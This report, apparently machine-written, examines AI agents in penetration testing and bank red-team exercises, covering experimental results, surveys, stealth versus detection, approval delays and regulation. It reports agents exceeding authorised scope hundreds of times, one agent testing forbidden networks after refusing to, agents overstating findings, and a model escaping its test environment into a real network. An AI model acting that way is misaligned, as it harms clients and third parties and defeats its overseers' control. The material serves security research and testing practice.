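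If all of a testing firm's testers use the same model, a second tester will often repeat the first one's route, and so will the firm that tests the client next year if it uses that model too. The firm could have one person work without AI for part of the week, or use a different model for the second attempt. The mixed version of ARTEMIS changed its supervising model between sessions for this reason. It did much better than the GPT-5 version, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the variety of models alone.

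The agent working alone scored higher than the average tester who had its help, but all 22 of its findings were in the outer zone. It kept working on a website content management system. One tester in the AI group started with the same system, saw that they were making no progress, and told the agent to switch to the finance application, which provided a way past the outer zone.

Yu and colleagues conclude that getting deeper into the network remains difficult without a person, but a single run by the agent alone is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, so an agent exactly as good as they were would fail 35% of the time. Model fees were about $7.50, or 5% of what the researchers paid each tester, so 20 runs by the agent alone would have cost about as much as one more participant.

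### What people did while the agent worked

All 20 testers in the AI group began by handing the whole task to the AI. They then intervened 1,131 times in total. The median tester intervened 44 times in eight hours, or once every 11 minutes, but the number ranged from 8 to 182.

Two researchers classified each intervention by purpose, and some interventions had more than one. In 48%, the tester told the agent what to do next, and in 21% they restricted or stopped it. They gave it information in 17% and approved a proposal in another 17%. Only 40 interventions, fewer than 4%, corrected a mistake. The stage with the most interventions, at 31%, was after a break-in, when testers were trying to extend their access.

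The agent continued on the same path after 65% of interventions, switched to another after 31%, and added a new direction after the rest. Its path changed 45% of the time when testers gave directions or set limits, compared with 16% for other interventions.

A single decision could still determine the outcome. The agent told two testers that it had run out of options. One told it to search more widely, and it got into the internal network, while the other accepted its judgement and stopped. When another tester asked why an attack was taking suspiciously long, the agent found the fault and took full control of an internal machine. In one case, the agent also corrected a tester who had misread the network's routing.

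People who intervened more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70), while token use correlated less strongly with score (0.54). Of two testers who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. This doesn't prove that intervening caused the higher score, since testers have more to decide when a test is going well. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens, so more computing may be able to replace some human attention.

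### Testing outside the scope

Yu and colleagues also measured overreach, using the screen recordings and the agent's logs to count every operation against a machine outside the scope. A scan of a whole forbidden subnet counted as one operation, however many addresses it covered.

Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI went outside the scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Testers with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, and those without it took eight. Four people took 87% of the 505, but even without them and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with AI went outside the scope, compared with two of 16 without it.

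Greater opportunity may explain some of this. A tester who gets inside can see more networks, including forbidden ones, and four times as many people got inside with AI as without it. But opportunity can't explain all of it, because at least two of the 15 had no findings inside. The agent alone had none there either, yet it overreached 73 times.

The testers had told the agent the scope at the start. In one run, the tester asked it to check the connection to two permitted subnets, and it discovered a third and tested that as well. Another agent refused to touch networks outside the scope but touched them later in the same run. In another case, the agent offered a forbidden network as one of several options and the tester picked it. The agent later recognised that the network wasn't in the original scope but carried on because it treated the tester's choice as authorisation.

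This is a problem whenever a tester approves the agent's proposals, because the tester may assume that the agent has already checked them against the scope and approve them without checking. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope with technical controls such as an allow-list.

Lin and colleagues saw no overreach on the university network. One person's only job there was to watch the agent, while the testers in the second study were also trying to break in. The university's scope covered 12 whole subnets, so an agent may have had less reason to leave it. The studies also counted overreach differently, and searching logs afterwards probably catches more than watching live.

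### The extra checking

The AI group's reports contained 411 possible findings, and those of the group without AI contained 139. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the AI group's findings and about 19% of the other group's. The AI-assisted reports were somewhat less accurate, but most of the extra review work came from the larger number of findings. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each possible finding, checking one person's report takes about five hours with AI and under two without. The time per valid finding is nearly the same, at 20 minutes with AI and 19 without.

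On these figures, an eight-hour test with AI needs more than three extra hours of review, so a firm that plans its reviews around the old volume will still run out of time. The 15 minutes may also be too low, because the evidence for a single finding was often spread over several of the 2,250 files the agents left.

A hurried reviewer could miss these errors. One report described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another tester with the same finding told the agent to write that the attack was incomplete, and it did. A third report described a real password theft but named the wrong machine. Agents also left out results from earlier in the day until testers asked them to look again.

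### What 167 testers reported

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. In the past year, 159 had used language models for this work, and more than half of these mainly used general coding agents. Only 9% relied mainly on a chat assistant.

The survey sorted users by the same four ways of dividing the work that Tarnholt's tester could choose from. Sixty of the 159, or 38%, mostly gave the AI a goal and let it find the route. In CREST's survey, 9% of providers reported autonomous testing. The two groups are very different, because CREST asked firms that have contracts with clients, while Yu and colleagues reached individuals through security communities, 38% of whom didn't work in security. About 96% of the responses Yu and colleagues received came from internet addresses in mainland China. People who like AI may also have been more willing to answer.

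Respondents could name up to two problems that they met most often:

| Problem | Single questions (18 people) | Subtasks (27) | Joint decisions (54) | Whole goals (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical judgements | 17% | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| Misunderstanding the target or where to attack | 56% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
| Losing track of a complex environment | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Going beyond the scope or safety limits | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |

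People who delegated whole goals complained least about complex environments and most about scope. This doesn't show that delegation makes complexity easier to handle, because testers may delegate whole goals only on simple networks. Respondents could also name at most two problems, so more mentions of one leave less room for others. The figures on scope do agree with the experiment. One respondent attributed the scope problem partly to scaffolds compressing long records.

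Use of AI fell only slightly in the later stages of a test. Of those who answered, 93% used it in more than a quarter of cases to analyse weaknesses and choose where to attack, and 82% did so for work after a break-in. Only 44% thought AI could do the first kind of work with little or no checking, and 38% thought so of the second.

Even if AI could do all the technical work of a penetration test by itself, 85% of respondents said they would keep people involved. Of these, who could give up to two reasons, 66% named controlling risks and safety limits, 54% named checking results, and 41% named making decisions about the attack and understanding the target.

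The last two reasons suggest that many people hadn't fully accepted the assumption, since an AI that could do all the technical work would also understand the target. Testers also have an interest in saying that clients still need them. The first reason is stronger, because a system that is good at breaking into networks can still go where it shouldn't, as the 505 actions showed.

### Breadth, depth and judgement

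In both studies, agents were good at examining many possible weaknesses. ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once and keep going for ten hours, and the agent alone in the second study had four times as many findings as the average person without AI. But a group of people can examine a wider range of weaknesses than one agent. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, most of which only one or two people had noticed.

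Both agents misjudged how promising a route was. ARTEMIS left machines before it had found the most serious weakness, while the agent in the second study stayed too long with one program. More persistence would therefore have helped ARTEMIS but made the other agent's problem worse. People were better at judging routes on average, but not reliably. The professional who never returned to the directory server misjudged a lead, as did the tester who accepted the agent's report that there was nothing left to try.

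AI also helped ordinary competitors more than the best ones in a hacking competition. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Hack The Box event in November 2025 where teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. Only one team, a human one, solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The challenges were puzzles, however, and the teams had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

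Top competitors who work without AI are becoming harder to find. At Hack The Box's 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, so the person who scored 158 may belong to a shrinking group.

Both studies leave out some of what clients pay for. Neither had a security team trying to catch the testers, and neither scored how well anyone understood the client's business.

### What a stronger model might change

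DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was new at the time of the second study but wasn't the strongest model available. DeepSeek released it in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. It scored 88.1 on CyberGym, which tests work on known software flaws, ahead of every listed rival. It trailed the leading American models on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests longer command-line tasks. These results are consistent with the agent finding 22 weaknesses in the outer zone but no way in.

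The agent's failure to get inside is therefore the result a stronger model is most likely to change. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but it started inside that network, so its success doesn't show that it could have crossed from the outer zone in Yu and colleagues' test. Still, a model that strong would probably have tried the finance application within its eight hours.

If a better model did get in, people would add less to the results than they did in this study. The agent alone already scored higher than the average person with AI, and its main disadvantage was depth. The strongest testers might still add something, particularly by trying routes that the model doesn't try. A better model might also widen the gap between good and average testers, since an expert can give it more ambitious instructions. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it used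 only one model.

Overreach is less likely to disappear as agents become more skilled. A stronger model might stay within scope more reliably, but it would also reach more machines and discover more networks next to the permitted ones. According to DeepSeek's technical report, agents sometimes wiped important system files in their test environments during training. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs in the evaluation that led to its July 2026 incident.

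Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the second study with a stronger model and 20 runs by the agent alone. They should also give half of the testers who use AI an allow-list. If those testers got inside as often as the other half, firms would know that enforcing the scope doesn't make tests shallower.

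## What red-team work still requires from experienced people

Nobody at Tarnholt noticed when the agent listed the company's payroll folder on Thursday evening. That hardly matters in a penetration test, but it would matter a great deal in a red-team exercise. Halmsund, an invented bank that handles Tarnholt's payments, has just hired a red team to find out whether its security staff would catch a particular criminal gang before the gang could alter a payment.

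Of the testers Yu and colleagues surveyed, 85% would keep people involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Some of the usual reasons for this will weaken as models improve, since a later model might do what current ones can't in December 2026. But even with better models, people will still have to make the decisions that nobody has the authority to hand over to a machine.

### What providers of threat-led tests allow

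CREST's November 2026 study of threat-led testing, which Pogorelec describes, focuses on financial services and draws on answers from 26 providers and two industry roundtables. 81% of the providers had gone beyond experimenting with AI, and 65% expect it to support at least 40% of their tasks over the next 12 months.

None of the eleven regulated providers that answered the questions about who may carry out testing actions allows AI to do so autonomously. One commercial provider does allow it. Eleven is a small sample. By the formula for planted weaknesses, even if up to 24% of regulated providers allowed autonomous testing, a random sample of 11 might include none of them.

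These facts concern permission and don't show that an agent would do the work badly. When CREST asked respondents about the main risks in delivering a test, 68% put scope and operational control in their top three, and 68% included client data and confidentiality. If a model runs on another company's servers, making it more capable doesn't reduce the confidentiality risk.

Nearly all respondents (92%) think a provider needs the client's explicit approval before it sends client information to an outside AI service, and 62% think the same of autonomous testing actions. CREST asked which uses most clearly require approval, so the other 38% may still think autonomous testing requires it.

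Getting that approval is awkward in a secret test. Halmsund's data-protection lawyer would normally review such a transfer, but she may not know the test exists. The bank has to either bring her into the small control team at the start or settle the question in a general contract beforehand.

### Staying undetected

Large banks usually have a security operations centre, where people watch for alerts and can disconnect a computer or lock an account. A red team has to reach its objective before they cut off its access.

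Researchers have rarely measured agents against defenders like these. The closest 2026 measurement comes from Irregular, whose tests cover single skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at evading detection stayed at about half. That rate may not hold against a human security team, which can investigate, compare alerts and change its defences during the attack.

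Zero Energy had no security team, only automated defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software on each computer that tries to block malicious activity. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it worked poorly on the simulated machines.

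Attackers' use of agents gives some idea of how agents behave outside the laboratory. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published on 19 November 2026, Justin Elze describes ARTEX, a framework that coordinates several agents and gives them attack tools. Most of the tools are old, but a model now reads each result and follows it up, so a lead that a busy person would have dropped gets another twenty attempts. Elze calls the number and breadth of these attempts "volume of fire".

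Elze writes that an intrusion using AI agents can be both successful and noisy. He cites an October report by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, in which intruders using ARTEX rapidly probed permissions on a cloud service and left hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on a web server. An operator can make the agents quieter by slowing them down, but then loses some of the speed and breadth that made them useful.

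An attacker on the internet can often risk being noticed. If a company blocks one address, the attacker can try from another or move on to the next company. Inside Halmsund, the red team may lose its foothold if somebody takes a single alert seriously, and the defenders will then search every other machine for the same traces. An ordinary office computer that normally contacts five servers is also easy to spot if it suddenly contacts 200.

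A rough calculation shows how the risk of detection grows with the number of actions. If each action independently has a chance $q$ of raising an alert that somebody acts on, the chance of completing $N$ actions unnoticed is $(1-q)^N$. The numbers below are invented.

| Attacker | Actions | Chance of a response per action | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tester | 60 | 1% | 55% |
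| Agent, equally quiet per action | 600 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Same agent after cutting 80% of its actions | 120 | 1% | 30% |
| Agent with 600 actions, ten times quieter | 600 | 0.1% | 55% |

Alerts aren't independent, because a security team may group fifty of them into one case or ignore the first forty. Still, the third row suggests an easy way for agents to improve. In the experiments by Singer and colleagues, many of the command-line agent's commands were irrelevant to any working attack. A model that plans better needs fewer commands, so it is harder to detect even with no added skill at stealth.

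This reason for keeping people rests on a capability gap that may well close, but Irregular's flat score suggests it may not close as fast as the others. Most tests in this field reward an agent for reaching the goal and don't penalize it for triggering alerts on the way, so developers have little to measure improvement against.

For now, an experienced red-teamer at Halmsund decides when to wait. She may wait three days for an administrator to log in rather than scan for another route, because she has noticed that the security team reacts to scans. An AI agent can wait too, but someone has to tell it what it would gain by waiting.

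### How approval delays distort the result

Halmsund's provider lets an agent propose actions, and a tester approves each important one. This protects the bank, but it also changes the attack that the bank is paying to test its detection against. CREST warns in its report that human approval can delay a simulated attack and so affect the assessment of detection and response.

Suppose the agent's first action on an office computer raises an alert at 10:00. The agent needs 20 minutes to find a way to the next computer, and the security team needs 45 minutes to disconnect the first one.

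| Event | No approval needed | Approval takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Agent is ready to move on | 10:20 | 10:20 |
| Agent reaches the next machine | 10:20 | Never; it would have been 11:00 |
| Security team disconnects the first machine | 10:45 | 10:45 |
| Apparent lesson | The defenders were too slow | The defenders stopped the attack |

The defenders' actions are the same in both columns. With the approval step, Halmsund's board would read that its security team had contained an intruder, even though a real attacker using the same agent would already have been on the next machine for 25 minutes.

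Delay can also make defenders look worse than they are. Many detection rules count events over a short period, for example 20 failed logins in ten minutes. An agent that waits for permission before each login never triggers such a rule, but the criminal it imitates would.

Human red teams have always paused to get the client's approval before risky steps, but these pauses distort a test more the faster an agent works. A 40-minute pause makes a three-hour step by a person about a fifth longer, while it triples the length of a 20-minute step by an agent.

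CREST recommends that testers document changes to the testing conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. At Halmsund, the log should record when the agent asked, when the tester answered and what the defenders did in between. The control team can also approve groups of actions in advance, such as any login with a named test account on 12 named machines, while still approving actions on the payment systems individually.

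Subtracting the waiting time afterwards shows how fast the attack would have been, but not how the security team would have coped under that pressure. When the two sides replay the attack together at the end of the exercise, they can rerun some steps at full speed. This tests the detection software fairly well, but by then the security staff already know what is coming.

### Imitating a particular attacker

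A red-team exercise should test Halmsund's defences against the gang it fears, and the strongest possible attack may be a poor test of those defences. If the gang buys stolen passwords and phones the help desk, a red team that breaks in with a newly invented technique has tested the wrong defences.

In CREST's study, 86% of the providers that use AI to imitate attackers report better accuracy and realism, though they are judging their own work. They say AI speeds up intelligence analysis, matches known attackers' methods more effectively and helps build tools. CREST also warns that biases in models and their training data can introduce generic patterns that make different attackers hard to tell apart.

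A provider could run an inexpensive test of whether an AI can imitate specific gangs. The AI plans ten attacks, five in the style of each of two gangs, and an analyst who knows both tries to match each unlabeled plan to the right gang. If she guesses at random on each plan, she will get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. If she does no better than guessing, the imitation is generic, however realistic each plan looks.

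Insiders are a harder case. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to the UK's threat-led testing scheme for finance, stresses the value of simulating highly privileged insiders, because defences may be less concentrated inside the network than at its edge. A dishonest employee of Halmsund knows that one colleague approves everything on Friday afternoons. The agent can use that fact once someone provides it, but won't find it in public reports on criminal gangs.

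Most of this is a gap in knowledge that better intelligence and better models can narrow. Choosing which attacker to simulate, however, is a management decision, and a wrong choice is a management error even if a model suggested it. Under CBEST, a threat-intelligence provider draws up evidence-based profiles of attackers and turns them into scenarios, which the bank approves before the testers carry them out.

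### Deceiving staff and entering buildings

Halmsund's help desk resets passwords by telephone. An AI agent with a cloned voice could call forty branches in an afternoon and keep track of every answer, which no human caller could do. Language models write convincing messages and voice-cloning technology is widely available, so it is hard to argue that people must make the calls because AI can't.

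CREST's study treats cloned voices, synthetic video and personalised messages as an ethical matter. Testers can use them to check whether staff verify a caller and know when to escalate, but they need a justification, authorisation, and safeguards in proportion to the possible harm. Halmsund's chief executive may authorise a test of the help desk, but that doesn't mean he may authorise a copy of the finance director's voice, so the provider should ask her as well.

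An employee who takes a call during a social-engineering test hasn't agreed to take part. An experienced caller abandons the pretext if the employee starts to cry or mentions a sick child, even if it is working. A model may learn to recognise distress as well as an experienced caller does. But if an automated campaign carries on despite the distress of forty people, somebody at the bank has to explain why it was allowed to, and saying that the agent misread their tone is a poor explanation. The control team should therefore set the pretexts, the number of calls and the reasons for ending one before the calls begin, and the final report shouldn't name the employees who were fooled.

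Physical intrusion is a simpler case. A language model can study a floor plan and suggest arriving with the caterers, but a person still has to enter the building. Cheap, capable robots might one day narrow this capability gap, though a robot in the lobby would be easy to notice. The person also carries a letter of authorisation and the control team's telephone number, so if a guard detains her, she can stop the exercise and prove who she is before anyone calls the police.

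### Protecting live services

A mistake during the test could stop real payments at Halmsund. Better models should make fewer technical mistakes, but the evidence that they respect limits is weaker. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is good at respecting the boundaries of a task. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of the same model found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. She writes for Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

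Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This is worrying for a bank, because an agent doesn't need exceptional skill to reach systems it shouldn't.

Technical limits can contain much of this, as they did at Tarnholt, but someone still has to decide how much risk to take within them. Suppose the agent proposes a command on the payment server that has a 2% chance of stopping payments for an hour, which would cost the bank €300,000. The expected loss is €6,000. A model can calculate this, and in a few years it may estimate the 2% better than any tester.

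But the model's calculation isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead, because Halmsund's customers would bear part of the loss and don't know about the test. Someone with authority over the service has to accept the risk on the bank's behalf. In a CBEST assessment, that person sits in the control group, which usually includes one expert for each system under test. Someone in the group may also know that the payment server takes four hours to restart, which would make the calculation wrong.

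### Judging what a break-in means

*Human-led, AI-assisted testing* (Peapell, 2026) summarises a common view in its subheading: "AI finds vulnerabilities. Humans understand risk." This fairly describes current practice, but it looks doubtful as a lasting division of labour.

In the second week of the test, the agent becomes an administrator of Halmsund's whole office network. The red team's objective, however, is to alter a payment file before it leaves at 16:30, and a reconciliation program compares that file with the customers' orders ten minutes earlier. The bank will catch the change unless the agent can also alter the orders, in which case the money is gone. A much smaller foothold that reached both the file and the orders would therefore be worse for the bank than control of the entire office network.

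A model can work this out if it has an accurate description of the payment process. Often there isn't one, because employees know the rules but haven't written them down, which also makes business-logic flaws hard to find. An experienced tester learns the rules by talking to the payments team after the test is no longer secret. The tester's advantage should shrink as banks write down more of their processes and connect models to them.

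CBEST ties each test to important business services and to possible effects on the wider economy. Halmsund's board has to decide whether the bank can tolerate a two-hour interruption to salary payments and whether to spend €2 million to prevent one. That decision depends on the bank's duties to its customers and on its other plans. The tester supplies evidence for it, and an AI could too.

### What regulators require of testers

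In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs threat-led tests, and the European Commission's regulation and the ECB's TIBER-EU framework set out the details. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run CBEST as part of their supervision.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms that the authorities select | Firms that the regulator asks, volunteers who agree it with the regulator, and some firms after an incident |
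| Who may carry it out | Outside testers for the most significant banks; other firms may use their own staff but need outside testers for every third test | An independent company with CBEST accreditation |
| Competence | Proven expertise, plus certification or a formal code of conduct; the outside team normally has a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each | A certified simulated attack manager as one of the main daily contacts |
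| Risk | An independent assurance or audit report on risk management, and professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence | A risk-management process that the testers agree with the firm |

In the EU, a bank that uses its own staff as testers must also ensure they are independent and competent (A&O Shearman, *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ*, 2025).

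CBEST testers must also assess how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, give regular updates, and write a report that normally reaches the regulator unredacted. One executive at the bank is accountable for the whole assessment. If the test's secrecy is compromised, or the control group suspects it has been, the group must tell the regulator immediately.

A model can't hold the certificate, buy the insurance or meet with the regulator. Better models won't change that, although new laws could. CREST's chief product officer, Sebastian Madden, similarly says in the announcement Simpson published that AI should enhance professionals' abilities "without diluting accountability".

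People in the business sometimes overstate this argument. None of the duties in the table requires a person to type the commands. Testing firms already answer for their scanners, which try thousands of things that nobody approves one by one. A firm could answer for an agent in the same way, provided that someone competent sets its limits, understands what it is doing and can stop it. The rules on accountability justify having an experienced person in charge, but anyone who wants human approval at every step has to defend that on grounds of safety or capability instead.

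The experience requirement may also become harder to meet. A future manager needs five years of penetration testing and red-team work, and junior testers have traditionally learned by doing the routine tasks that firms are now giving to agents. A firm that saves money on juniors today may have nobody who qualifies in 2031.

### The case for letting the agent run

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh warned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. It also expects open-weight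 models to reach a comparable level during 2027 and regards any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The NCSC also says the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection only helps if somebody responds in time, so it becomes more important to test the response at a realistic speed.

The usual red-team exercise can be criticised for requiring human approval before every step. If real attackers use agents that never ask permission, the exercise tests the defences against an outdated kind of attacker. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the model has become the attacker. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, an AI model's escape from its test environment into another company's production network in July 2026, and suspected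 Chinese attacks on several government organisations in August.

Booz Allen, a consultancy that advises governments on this subject, uses dramatic wording, but the incidents it describes matter. It says people in current attacks intervene "only at critical decision points", which is quite close to how a supervised red team works. Criminals make those decisions in seconds because they don't mind breaking things, but a responsible tester can't work that way on a live bank's systems.

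In *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, Jay Kaplan, chief executive of the testing company Synack, cites industry research in which 95% of organisations prioritise penetration testing but test only 32% of what an attacker could reach. He has a commercial interest in testing, and his figures support broader penetration testing, which agents do well. They have little relevance to red-team exercises, where the testers may deliberately use a single route.

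The way attackers currently use agents also favours broad testing. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the weekly newsletter of the NCSC's chief technology officer, described the November attacks as fast and large in scale, but aimed at well-understood weaknesses of low sophistication, and reported the same pattern a week later. Halmsund can prepare for such attacks without a twelve-week exercise by letting an agent test its internet-facing systems every night, within firm limits, and repairing the weaknesses the agent finds.

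The argument for autonomy is stronger for response times. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals much but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, the gang in Halmsund's scenario still wants to alter payments, but the scenario's timetable is out of date. The bank can learn little about an attacker who needs one night from a 2024 exercise in which the attackers took nine days to reach the payment system.

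Halmsund could therefore split the exercise. For most of the twelve weeks, people lead and the agent assists, and the testers approve its actions and log every wait. For two nights, the agent works towards a harmless objective without individual approvals, on a section of the live network that can't reach the payment systems. An experienced tester watches, ready to stop it, and the security team isn't told. If the team catches the agent in an hour but misses the human-led attack for six weeks, the bank should spend its money on detecting quiet intruders. If the team notices both but takes until morning to disconnect the agent, the bank needs someone with the authority to do so during the night.
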